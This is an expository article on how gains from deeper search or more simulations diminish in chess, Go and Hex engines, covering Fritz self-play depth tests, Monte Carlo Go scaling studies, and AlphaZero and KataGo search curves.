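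ChessBase, the company that sold Fritz, added this feature at Heinz's request. Starting in December 1999, he ran Fritz 6 on several PCs for months. Anyone could buy Fritz, unlike Belle or Hitech, so other researchers could repeat the experiment.

Fritz chose its openings from a large library, and the two sides swapped colours after each opening so that neither benefited from a favourable start. Heinz turned off endgame databases and learning between games, and gave both sides equal memory for storing positions. To calibrate the test, he also had identical eight-ply versions play each other 2,500 times. White scored 51.4%, close enough to even for Heinz to consider the openings fair.

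The remaining 14,650 games were matches between neighbouring depths:

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 |
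| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply fell by half, from 169 points to 84. The deeper side won less often and drew more often as depth increased, while its losses stayed at around 11%. Game length stayed about the same, averaging between 63 and 68 moves at every depth.

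Heinz tested the decline by calculating a 95% confidence interval for the score in each match. The lower bound was 69.8% for six plies against five, and higher for seven against six. In the last four matches, no upper bound exceeded 68.4%. Because the first two intervals don't overlap with the other four, a constant gain at all depths is very unlikely. This was the first statistically convincing demonstration of diminishing returns in chess self-play.

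The exact shape of the decline was less certain. Heinz thought his data still allowed one constant gain up to eight plies and a smaller constant gain after that, although he considered this highly unlikely because the scores fell steadily. His own ranges are evidence against a constant gain up to eight plies, since the range for seven plies against six started at 70.9% and didn't overlap with the range for eight against seven, which ended at 70.4%. The ranges for the last four matches overlap, so a constant gain from eight plies to 12 remained possible.

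The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* includes an objection to this kind of comparison. Going from 5 plies to 6 increases the depth by 20%, but going from 11 to 12 increases it by only 9%, so perhaps the fair comparison is 12 plies against 10. However, the amount of computation depends on the number of nodes searched, and with a constant branching factor b, each extra ply multiplies that number by b. A 12-ply program would therefore search b² times as many nodes as a 10-ply opponent, a much larger advantage than the 6-ply program had over the 5-ply one.

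### Haworth's recalculation

Heinz's test was stricter than necessary. In *Self-Play* (2003), Haworth recalculated the confidence levels from a larger version of the data, with 3,000 games in every match. The gains at 9, 10 and 11 plies changed to 134, 115 and 92 points, while the gain at 12 plies stayed at 84.

One of Haworth's two corrections concerned Heinz's requirement that the ranges for two matches' scores not overlap. That requirement allows for both scores being wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, which is unlikely when the matches are independent. The standard error of the difference between the scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. When the two errors are equal, this is about 1.4 times one of them, but Heinz's method effectively used 2 times.

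Heinz had also treated each draw as half a win and half a loss. A draw is much closer to the average result than a win or a loss is, so it adds less random variation. If d is the share of draws, the variance per game is

s × (1 − s) − d/4

In the match between 12 and 11 plies, this reduces the standard error by about a third.

With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the deeper side's score fell from 6 plies to 8, from 8 to 10 and from 10 to 12, as well as from 7 to 9 and from 9 to 11. He compared every second match because a program's evaluation may favour the side to move, which could make odd and even depths behave differently.

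Comparisons between neighbouring matches were less consistent. Haworth was only 68% confident that the score fell between the 8-ply and 9-ply matches, and 89.5% confident that it fell between the 11-ply and 12-ply matches. The score probably rose from six plies to seven. He asked whether returns might increase at first before declining, and whether the results were peculiar to Fritz.

Later experiments answered part of the second question. In 2013, a self-play experiment with another leading engine, Houdini 1.5a, also showed diminishing returns, and it related search depth to human ratings. Self-play gives only the rating differences between versions, so at least one version needs a rating from another source. The experiment estimated Houdini's rating at 20 plies by analysing the quality of play at that year's Candidates Tournament, an elite event for human players. It then used the self-play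 differences to calculate ratings for the other depths. If self-play exaggerates those differences, the ratings become less accurate further from 20 plies.

### Why an extra ply was worth less

Junghanns and colleagues suggested that deeper search may leave fewer errors to correct. If so, decisive games should become rarer as both sides improve. Fritz's results match that prediction, since the share of decisive games fell from 69.5% in the first match to 46.9% in the last, based on Haworth's larger totals.

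But if fewer errors were the only change, the deeper side's losses should have fallen in the same proportion as its wins, as in the simple model above, from 13.3% of games to 9.0%. At 12 plies, it actually lost 11.6% of games. Haworth noticed that losses had no clear trend and left the reason as an open question.

Another possible cause is the effect of draws on the Elo scale. Each draw pulls the score towards 50%, even if the deeper side still wins just as large a share of the decisive games. Suppose that share is 80%. With draws in 30% of games, the deeper side scores 71% and gains 156 points. With draws in 50% of games, it scores 65% and gains only 108. If draws were the whole explanation, the deeper side's share of decisive games would stay constant. Haworth's totals make it possible to check:

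| Depths in plies | Drawn | Deeper side's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 30.5% | 80.9% |
| 7 against 6 | 35.5% | 85.0% |
| 8 against 7 | 40.4% | 81.5% |
| 9 against 8 | 41.2% | 81.2% |
| 10 against 9 | 48.4% | 80.8% |
| 11 against 10 | 50.8% | 76.2% |
| 12 against 11 | 53.1% | 75.2% |

The share hardly changed from 8 plies to 10, so the rise in draws accounts for nearly all of the decline over that range. At 11 and 12 plies the share was clearly lower. If it had stayed at 80.9% while draws increased, the gain from the last ply would have been about 104 points instead of 84. Draws therefore explain about 55 of the 75 points lost between the first match and the last. The other 20 or so were probably lost because an extra ply had also become less useful in decisive games.

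Fewer errors lead to more draws, because a balanced game usually stays drawn unless somebody makes a mistake. If perfect play leads to a draw in chess, two nearly perfect programs would draw almost every game, and another ply would add almost nothing. Programmers disagreed about how close this limit was. In the forum discussion *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Uri Blass suspected that a program searching 40 plies in the middlegame, and more in the endgame, might be practically unbeatable with the right opening library. Hyatt replied that a program that searched deeper would keep winning games until its opponent could search to the end of the tree.

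Selective search is a different kind of explanation, because it changes what a ply means. Belle relied on brute force, but later programs saved time at the risk of errors. With null-move pruning, a program tests a position by giving the opponent a free move. If the position is still good enough, the program stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would also be good enough. With late move reductions, it searches unpromising moves to a smaller depth. Programs also search some forcing lines more deeply.

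By the late 1990s, these methods had reduced the branching factor of a typical strong program from about six to between two and three, so an extra ply required between 1 and 1.6 doublings of computation instead of 2.6. The extra ply is also less reliable, because the program may have cut short the line that mattered. Both effects lower the Elo gain per ply, but reducing the computation per ply does not by itself change the gain per doubling.

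Fritz was a selective program. Heinz's "fixed depth" meant only that the main search stopped at a given iteration, and Fritz still pruned and extended lines within it. His results therefore prove that Elo per ply fell, but they are weaker evidence about Elo per doubling. For the gain per doubling to have stayed constant while the gain per ply fell from 169 to 84, each ply would have had to take half as many doublings, as it would if the branching factor fell from 4 to 2, for example. That is a large change over five plies, but Heinz's match tables have no node counts that would rule it out.

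In *Diminishing return*, Schröder, posting as Rebel, reported both depth and time for a self-play test of his program ProDeo. The 15-ply version gained 93 points over the 14-ply version. The two versions used about 128 and 64 hours, so the extra ply almost exactly doubled the time. The match had only 101 games, which leaves a margin of error of up to 70 points either way. Still, the test shows why gains per ply from different periods are so hard to compare. Belle averaged 217 points per ply, more than twice ProDeo's gain, but at a branching factor of 5.5 that comes to only about 88 points per doubling.

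Hyatt later gave rough figures for more selective programs in a forum thread started by the user jack512. He estimated that an extra ply added about 50 points and often required less than a doubling of time, while a doubling of time typically added 50 to 70 points. He thought the gain per doubling was a bit lower than 30 years earlier and was falling, but by much less than the gain per ply.

Another participant in Blass's discussion asked whether programmers saw diminishing returns because their engines pruned so much, or had added the pruning because they expected diminishing returns. Self-play at fixed depths can't answer that question. Hyatt also doubted that matches between depth N and depth N + 1 were much use for measuring the value of a ply, since the estimate could easily be too high or too low.

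### Forecasts from a curve that bends

After researchers had accepted that gains from speed diminish, forecasters still had to decide how quickly. In Uski's newsgroup discussion, John Stanback supposed that a top program might be rated 2200 at 1,000 nodes a second and gain 70 points from the next doubling, with each later gain 10% smaller than the one before. His table reaches 2763 at 64 million nodes a second. Under that assumption, the total gain would always be less than 700 points, so the program would stay below 2900 at any speed.

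Schröder was far more optimistic, and after his ProDeo matches he expected engines to pass 4,000 Elo within 10 to 15 years. This forecast depends on gains continuing at depths nobody has tested and on engines getting faster or better at searching.

Kai Laskos fitted two curves to a set of noisy self-play results in Blass's discussion, one in which the gain per ply eventually falls towards zero and one in which it levels off at a constant value. Both fitted the data about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91, and gave almost the same gains at shallow depths. But at 80 plies, one predicted a gain of 30 points for the next ply and the other 102.

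## Monte Carlo Go programs and the errors that more simulations did not fix, 2006 to 2016

Go programmers had a more basic problem than chess programmers, because nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19×19 points, or 9×9 for shorter games, and try to surround territory. A liberty is an empty point next to a connected group of stones, and a group comes off the board when the opponent fills its last liberty. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whether a group will get two eyes may depend on moves far ahead, so a program can't tell much about who is winning by counting stones or liberties.

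### Judging a position by random games

From 2006, the leading programs evaluated a position by finishing the game many times in simulations called playouts. In each playout, the program picked partly random moves for both sides until the board was full, then counted the score. If Black won 600 of 1,000 playouts, the program estimated Black's winning chance at 60%.

These programs used Monte Carlo tree search and evaluated positions with playouts, where AlphaZero uses a value network. Each visit ends with one playout, so the playout counts in studies from this period are also visit counts.

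Playouts were rarely uniformly random. The open-source program Pachi goes through a list of rules, such as capturing stones, rescuing stones in danger and matching 3×3 patterns near the last move (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012, *PACHI*). On the 19×19 board it normally applies each rule with 80% probability, and plays a random move if no rule produces one.

There were good reasons to expect steady gains from faster hardware. In theory, the basic algorithm reaches perfect play if it runs long enough, because the tree eventually contains every line. People also usually said that each doubling of computing power added a constant amount of strength, and that the work was easy to divide among many processors. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) points out that if both of these claims were true, a big cluster should have been much stronger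 than any human in games where a single computer already played like a beginner.

### The scaling studies

Don Dailey, who ran a server where Go programs played each other, organised a large study on the 9×9 board in 2008. It rated the programs MoGo and FatMan at many levels, each with twice as many visits as the one below. GNU Go, an older program that relied on handwritten knowledge, had a fixed rating of 1800. *Computer are strong?!*, by topazg, gives figures from the study that imply MoGo's rating rose from 2063 at about 8,000 visits to 2959 at about 4.2 million. The average gain per doubling fell from 135 points over the first three doublings to 96 over the next three and 67 over the last three.

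Bourki and colleagues, who worked on MoGo, measured the same effect in self-play. One copy had N visits per move and the other had 2N. The Elo columns convert their scores:

| N | Score of 2N, 9×9 | Elo gain | Score of 2N, 19×19 | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

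Returns diminished in the strict sense on both boards. Draws can't explain this decline, though they explained most of the decline for Fritz in chess, because a game of Go almost always has a winner. Komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second, normally includes a half-point that prevents ties.

Bourki and colleagues found the same pattern in Havannah, a game about connecting parts of a board. With the slower, better-informed playouts that worked best in practice, a program using 10,000 visits scored only 52% against one using 5,000, with a stated error of 1.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. They also warned that published experiments usually used far fewer simulations than tournament games, where another doubling would probably help even less.

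Richard Segal ran a similar test on Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, while working to run it on an IBM supercomputer. According to a message from Segal that Nick Wedd (2011) quotes, Fuego played 1,000 games against itself on the 19×19 board, with N minutes for one side and 2N for the other. Each doubling of time helped less than the one before. The exponential curve that Segal fitted to the results levelled off far below perfect play and possibly below the best programs of the time. By this estimate, Fuego on its 32-core competition machine was already within 500 points of the highest rating it could reach.

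Wedd objected that shrinking gains don't imply a ceiling. The total has a limit if each gain is 10% smaller than the last, as in Stanback's chess forecast. But if successive doublings add 100, 50, 33 and 25 points, so that the nth doubling adds 100/n, the total eventually passes any limit. Segal himself accepted that curve fitting might not distinguish a true ceiling from extremely slow improvement. Dailey called all evidence of a ceiling anecdotal unless somebody had played a few thousand games at a day per move.

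Baudiš and Gailly's results also count against a universal ceiling. They raised Pachi from 15,625 visits per move to 8 million, or nine doublings, against Fuego at a fixed 550,000. They normally played 5,000 games per test and used the komi to handicap Pachi so that the matches weren't too one-sided. Pachi gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range and about 50 at the top, with no sign of a plateau. They stopped there because each game already took more than nine hours.

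The studies therefore agree that gains per doubling fell. It remained unclear whether the gains would ever reach zero at a practical budget, and the answer probably differed between programs.

### Self-play and other opponents

Dailey also checked whether his ratings depended on the opponents by matching MoGo against GNU Go alone, with up to 500 games per level. McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded the results to GNU Go's developers. In the main study, where many of MoGo's opponents were other copies of MoGo, its rating rose by 1,016 points from level 3 to level 9, or 169 per doubling. Against GNU Go alone, it rose by 700 points, or 117 per doubling.

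Dailey had mistakenly set GNU Go to level 10 in the new matches instead of level 8, the setting used in the main study. Level 8 seemed stronger in a follow-up test. If so, the new matches overstated MoGo's strength, and correcting the mistake would widen the gap at high budgets. Dailey had expected some disagreement between the two sets of ratings but was surprised by its size.

The gap was even larger for Pachi. When it went from one processor core to two with the same thinking time, it gained 380 points in self-play but only 150 against Fuego. Going from 2 machines to 128 added 340 points in self-play and 200 against Fuego. Baudiš and Gailly called self-play results rather misleading and urged other teams to report matches against different programs.

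Shared mistakes are one reason for the difference. Suppose a program misjudges a certain kind of fight at every budget, and an outside opponent wins 20% of their games because of it. The program can't score more than 80% against that opponent, so its measured rating can't rise more than 241 points above the opponent's. In self-play, both copies have the same weakness, so the one with more visits can keep increasing its score by playing better everywhere else.

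Such a limit would look like a plateau. Bourki and colleagues cite a report by Hideki Kato, co-author of the program Zen, that his program's results against GNU Go levelled off as its computing budget grew. Dailey's top two levels of MoGo also scored about the same against GNU Go, at 95% and 94%, but he had too few games at those scores to show that MoGo had stopped improving.

### Random error and shared error

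The error in a playout estimate has two parts. Let V be the true value of a position for Black, which is 1 if Black wins with perfect play and 0 otherwise. Let q be the probability that Black wins a playout from that position. After N independent playouts, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(V − q)² + q × (1 − q) / N

The first term is bias, an error that all the playouts share because they choose their moves by the same rules, and it doesn't depend on N. The second term is random error from the limited number of playouts, and it shrinks as N grows. Silver and Tesauro (2009) note in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* that with many playouts, the bias dominates and the random error can be ignored.

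Suppose Black is lost, so V is 0, but wins 36% of playouts:

| Playouts | Typical random error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| 128,000 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The extra playouts only make the program more certain of the wrong number.

This calculation applies to playouts from a single position. A growing tree can remove shared error by reaching later positions that the playouts judge correctly, but this may take a very long time. Segal gives the example of a move that looks good for a million visits before the search finds a refutation. If the move has won 60% of those visits and loses every later one, its average falls below 50% only after another 200,000 visits. The same delay can occur at each level of the tree, so deeper refutations take longer to correct the error.

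Stronger moves in the playouts did not always make the search stronger. Silver and Tesauro tested this on tiny boards, where they trained some playout policies to play well and others to be balanced, meaning that the two sides' mistakes cancel out on average. On the 5×5 board, the strongest policy had a rating of 947 when it played on its own, and the best balanced policy had 719. When each supplied the playouts for a simple Monte Carlo search, the search rated 1159 with the strongest policy and 1367 with the balanced one. Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010) later showed that training playouts for balance also worked for a leading program, Erica, on the 9×9 board.

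Balance was difficult to measure in a full program. Fernando and Müller (2013), in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, counted blunders, defined as moves that reverse the result of the game. A playout with an even number of blunders still ends with the right winner. When they removed Fuego's rule for rescuing endangered stones, the share of blunders in playout games fell from 3.0% to 2.1%, and games with an even number rose from 72 to 85 out of 100. Although the playouts seemed better on both measures, the full search using them won only 18% of its games against normal Fuego.

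One cause was long runs of blunders in some playouts. In one position, whether a white group lived depended on a single point, which was the only correct move for both players. The playouts had no rule for finding it, so both sides kept missing it. Whether the number of blunders was even or odd depended on how many other moves were available.

### A capturing race, move by move

Bourki and colleagues looked for positions that beginners could solve but that programs still got wrong when given more visits. They chose capturing races, in which two opposing groups can't both survive and each side tries to fill the other's liberties first.

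In one of their positions, it was Black's turn and Black's group had two more liberties than White's. Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. To see why, suppose Black has five liberties and White has three, with none in common:

1. Black plays elsewhere, and White fills a liberty. Black has four left and White has three.
2. Black plays elsewhere again, and White fills another. Each side has three.
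3. Black now fills a liberty, and White does the same. Each side has two.
4. They repeat this, and each side has one.
5. Black fills White's last liberty and captures the group.

Black can therefore ignore the race twice and still win it. In a second position, Black has to join the race immediately.

Bourki and colleagues ran MoGo at least 1,000 times on each position. They also tried two ways of using a solver that could work out who would win a race. The "expertise" version gave extra credit in the tree to moves that the solver considered necessary. The "conditioning" version threw away any playout that contradicted the solver and played it again. The table shows how often each version chose a good move:

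| Version | Black must join the race, 1,000 visits | Race already won, 1,000 visits | Race already won, 30,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGo | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| With expertise | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| With conditioning | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| With both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

In the race that Black had already won, every version did worse with 30,000 visits than with 1,000. A likely explanation is that Black sometimes lost the race in playouts because the random moves failed to answer White. An extra black move there made such losses rarer, so it raised Black's playout average even though it was worthless against a competent opponent. This small difference may have had little influence on MoGo's choice of move until there were enough visits to measure it.

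The solver correctly identified the winner of the race, but a playout could agree with it even if Black had spent two unnecessary moves on winning. The program therefore still misjudged the race's effect on the rest of the board. The team tried many versions of the solver, and none scored above 50% against ordinary MoGo in self-play.

Some programmers blamed a shortcut called RAVE. It judges a move partly by playouts in which the move came later, which gives the search an early estimate for moves it has hardly tried. Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, had posted a position where this fails. White has to play at the point B2 immediately, because playing there later loses. In most of the playouts that RAVE counts, White plays there later, so RAVE rates the only good move as terrible.

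In Pachi's version of the formula, RAVE's weight falls as a move receives more visits of its own. But a move with a terrible RAVE score gets few visits, so a misleading score can keep influencing the search for a long time. Baudiš wrote in topazg's forum thread that the search could get stuck in deep valleys that were exceedingly hard to escape. But MoGo still misplayed the capturing races when Bourki and colleagues removed RAVE, so RAVE can't be the whole explanation.

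### Two safe groups and seki

Fuego showed another weakness against professionals in Barcelona in 2010. Müller (2012), in *Barcelona, 2010*, reports that Fuego won one of its two 9×9 games with White and reached a winning position in the other, but suffered one-sided losses in both games with Black.

Fuego's loss to Ping-Chiang Chou followed a common pattern. Black opens in the centre and builds a wall through the middle of the board, and White makes a group on each side. If both groups live, Black doesn't have enough territory. Chou considered the game over at move 12, but Fuego estimated its chances at near 50% then and for the next thirty moves. A low-ranked amateur dan player could have kept both white groups alive, but Fuego's playouts often killed one of them.

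Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), tested the leading programs for this weakness. They built 15 positions on the 9×9 board in which Black was to move but had already lost, because White had two safe groups. In two further versions of each position, they added stones to make one group or the other so solid that even random moves would almost never kill it.

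The two fights are mostly independent, so their survival rates multiply. If each group survives 80% of playouts, both survive in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and Black's estimated chance is 36%. With only one group at risk, it is 20%. The correct value is zero in both cases. Tree search could often resolve a single fight, but the moves of two fights can interleave in many orders, and the combined sequences were too long for it to resolve.

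Huang and Müller repeatedly doubled the number of visits from 1,000 to 128,000 and checked whether each program put Black's chances at or below 30%, 40% or 50%. Of the seven programs that could report their estimates, most failed more than half of the two-group positions even at the 50% limit. At the 30% limit, Fuego solved none of the 15, even with 128,000 visits, and Gomorra solved only one, with 8,000 visits. Zen, whose developers had described its playouts as slow but very well informed, did by far the best.

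A second test used 33 positions with seki, in which opposing groups share liberties that neither side can fill without being captured. A playout that keeps choosing random moves will eventually fill one. Each program had to find a winning move, which was sometimes a pass. Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 at their best visit counts. Fuego, whose playouts included no knowledge of seki, failed about half. More visits generally helped only slightly. Aya was the exception, improving from 27 correct answers at 1,000 visits to 32 at 128,000.

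Huang and Müller chose these positions to be difficult, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such positions occur in ordinary games. The results do show that a program can get stronger on average while hardly improving at a particular kind of position. More simulations could also affect two programs of similar overall strength very differently.

Better knowledge in the playouts often reduced errors more effectively than extra simulations, and its value could increase with search. Removing the 3×3 patterns from Pachi's playouts lowered its rating by 324 points at about 5,000 visits, 447 at 20,000 and 502 at 250,000. The first figure comes from games against GNU Go and the others from games against Fuego, so the trend is only approximate. Berliner's team found the opposite with Hitech and Lotech, where extra search seemed to make up for some of the missing chess knowledge. Deeper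 search in Go relied on playouts at the leaves, and the patterns reduced an error that more playouts would have repeated.

Handwritten rules improved the programs only gradually. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the highest ratings on Dailey's CGOS server and found slow progress from 2006 to 2012. The top rating on the 19×19 board jumped in 2016, when programmers introduced deep learning. Value networks estimated positions much better than playouts did, but a network repeats its error every time it evaluates the same position. Attackers later found such a weakness in how KataGo judges groups that form a ring.

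## AlphaZero and engines with learned evaluation, 2017 to 2026

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that evaluated positions with a neural network instead of playouts. The network learned only from games the program played against itself. DeepMind rated the program both with and without search, which shows how much strength the search added.

### What search adds to a strong network

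In DeepMind's *Nature* paper, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and its network alone had a rating of 3,055. Wang and colleagues point out that 3,055 is close to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144, the rating of the version that had beaten the professional Fan Hui. The network could therefore play at about a professional's level without looking ahead, and search added another 2,130 points.

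The rating gap between the network and the full program is too large to measure in direct matches. According to the Elo formula, the network would score about one point in 200,000 games. The estimate of the gap depends on games against programs of intermediate strength, and on the assumption that rating gaps add up.

Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's strongest network at the time was about 325 rating points stronger with eight visits per move than with no search, and about 1,762 points stronger with 512 visits. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits. The six doublings from eight visits to 512 added an average of about 240 points each.

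Learned evaluation also made chess engines much stronger with little or no search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, Mike (2019) limited Leela to one node per move, which amounts to no search, and matched it against Stockfish 10 at several node limits. Leela scored 91.5% over 53 games even when Stockfish had 750 nodes. Stockfish 10 still had a handwritten evaluation, so it needed some search to notice simple threats that a trained policy often recognises immediately. Curves of playing strength against node count therefore start at very different levels for the two kinds of engine, and comparing their slopes can be misleading.

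### AlphaZero's thinking-time chart

In their AlphaZero preprint of December 2017, Silver and colleagues plotted Elo against thinking time per move for chess and shogi. The chess chart sets zero Elo at the strength of Stockfish with 40 milliseconds per move, and the shogi chart sets it at that of Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, with the same time. They concluded that AlphaZero "scaled more effectively with thinking time" than either opponent, and that this cast doubt on the widespread belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games.

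They didn't give slopes or say how many games were behind each point, so the size of the advantage per doubling is uncertain. However, their figures for search speed show how differently the engines used the same amount of time:

| Engine | Positions per second | Positions in 40 ms | Positions in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4.8 million |
| Stockfish | 70 million | 2.8 million | 4.2 billion |
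| AlphaZero, shogi | 40,000 | 1,600 | 2.4 million |
| Elmo | 35 million | 1.4 million | 2.1 billion |

AlphaZero's curve of strength against thinking time could be steeper than Stockfish's simply because it started with a smaller search, where gains tend to be larger. Going from 40 milliseconds to a minute is about 10.6 doublings for both engines. At 40 milliseconds, AlphaZero had made only a few thousand visits, while Stockfish had already searched millions of positions, and an alpha-beta engine gains much less from a doubling at that point than it does at a few thousand positions.

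The choice of baseline, however, may have made Stockfish's curve steeper, because its chart compares it with a faster-moving copy of itself, and self-play usually exaggerates the gains from search. This makes it harder to dismiss AlphaZero's even steeper curve as a measurement error, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the search method.

*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) provides a better test because it uses both search methods with the same small chess network. Alpha-beta reached a rating of 2,575 at six plies and 2,513 at seven, which Alsakka interprets as a plateau. Monte Carlo tree search reached 2,749 with 800 visits. His explanation, like Silver and colleagues', is that averaging cancels out many of the network's errors.

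These results are weak evidence for it. The drop from six plies to seven is smaller than the margin of error of about 100 points. The same network without search also had ratings from 1,661 to 2,187 across the alpha-beta tests, so ratings from different tests aren't really comparable.

### Objections to the match settings

Many chess programmers were more interested in AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish. Soon after the preprint appeared, Tord Romstad argued that the conditions had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. Both sides had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for critical ones. The version used was also a year old, ran on more threads than its developers had tested thoroughly, and had too little memory for its hash table.

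A hash table stores search results so that the engine doesn't have to repeat the work when it reaches the same position by another route. Stockfish's table was one gigabyte. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish would search 4.2 billion positions in a minute, which leaves about a quarter of a byte for each. The Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends 64 megabytes per thread for games with one minute per side and 0.6 seconds added per move, which would be four gigabytes for 64 threads. Those games are far faster than AlphaZero's match. The advice is for newer versions, but it supports Romstad's complaint.

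The small hash table also matters for the thinking-time chart, because Silver and colleagues used the same Stockfish configuration as their baseline. A longer search has to overwrite more of its stored results, so a lack of memory weakens the engine more at one minute than at 40 milliseconds. This would have made Stockfish's curve flatter.

Sixty-four threads also don't search as efficiently as one very fast thread. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's documentation, estimates that 64 threads were about 50% efficient in one set of fast games, meaning they needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as a single thread. The loss was smaller in longer searches, so it should have been smaller at a minute per move.

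The version of the paper that Silver and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018 addressed most of the objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and a 32-gigabyte hash table. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. Its score of 57.5% equals an advantage of 52 Elo points, down from 100 in the earlier match. The first match had a margin of error of about 33 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The better conditions seem to have helped Stockfish, but AlphaZero was still clearly ahead.

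The *Science* version also included matches in which AlphaZero had less time than its opponent. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time. If its advantage at equal time was again about 52 points, cutting its time by nine-tenths lowered its rating by less than 52 points. That cut equals 3.3 halvings, so each halving lowered its rating by less than 16 points on average.

This result is impressive for AlphaZero, but it also shows that an engine can scale better than its opponent and still have a nearly flat curve. AlphaZero gained surprisingly little from extra time in this range, probably in large part because draws were frequent.

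### KataGo's nearly straight line

KataGo has a steeper curve. Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks, based on games between them, against visits on a logarithmic axis. The lines were approximately straight. Stronger networks had higher lines with a similar shape, so additional visits seemed to raise a strong network's rating about as much as a weak one's.

They needed this chart to estimate how well KataGo plays with no search, since they had few direct comparisons with people. Their calculation had four steps:

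1. They assumed that ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals, would score at least 90% against the best human with 80,000 visits per move. With an allowance for the program's stronger final version, this put it at 4,395 or higher on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional players.
2. An older KataGo network was about as strong as ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits, so they assumed that it would also be about as strong at 80,000.
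3. They extended the older network's line from 1,600 visits to 80,000, which gave a gain of about 834 points.
4. In 3,200 games against the older network with 1,600 visits, the newest network with no search won only 27, which put it about 823 points lower.

Subtracting 834 and 823 from 4,395 gives a rating of 2,738 for the newest network with no search.

Since 80,000 is 50 times 1,600, the gain per doubling in the third step is

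834 / log2(50) ≈ 148

This extrapolation isn't evidence that the line stays straight up to 80,000 visits. If the true gain were 100 points per doubling, the total would be 564 instead of 834, and the estimate for the network with no search would rise from 2,738 to 3,008. KataGo would still be superhuman with a modest amount of search.

The line may also bend at lower visit counts. Wang and colleagues' figures for the newest network imply 240 points per doubling from eight visits to 512, compared with 148 in the extrapolation. If networks really have lines of the same shape, the gain must have fallen somewhere in between. "Approximately linear" is a reasonable description of the chart, but it is also consistent with gradually diminishing returns.

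A copy of AlphaZero trained on Go had a similar slope at higher visit counts. Wang and colleagues cite ratings from earlier work in which it gained 1,040 points when its budget rose from 800 to 16,000 visits, or about 241 per doubling. But ratings over such large gaps depend heavily on the opponents used to link them. Using Pachi at two strengths and GNU Go as reference points, Wang and colleagues estimated the 800-visit version's rating on the human scale at 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174. These estimates correspond to ranks from nearly the best player in the world to roughly the top 300.

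KataGo's curve also comes entirely from games between related networks. In Dailey's tests, MoGo's gain per doubling was about 30% smaller against GNU Go alone. If self-play exaggerated KataGo's gains by the same proportion, 148 points would become about 102.

### Trading training for search in Hex

A developer can strengthen an engine by giving it more search or training a better network. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be almost any size, and draws are impossible.

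Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Each pair of versions he compared played 1,024 games. He also matched the best ones against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and set MoHex's rating to zero. This gives his curves of Elo against search a fixed upper end, which most such curves lack, so they show how far each player still was from perfect play.

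All the networks used 64 nodes per move during training. Jones then gave several versions trained on the 9×9 board between 1 and 512 nodes per move. As the number of nodes increased, their ratings rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to part of the data for one of these networks and accurately predicted the rest. Because that network never changed, all the variation came from the search.

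For a given rating on the 9×9 board, Jones found that

log10(search compute) = −1.2 × log10(training compute) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

where search compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on a move. Ten times as much training therefore replaces about 15 times as much search, until the search is down to a single node. The formula also implies that doubling the search with the same amount of training adds log10(2) / 0.004, or about 75 points. Because Jones rounds 0.004 to one digit, the gain could be anywhere from 67 to 86 points.

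Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggests that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

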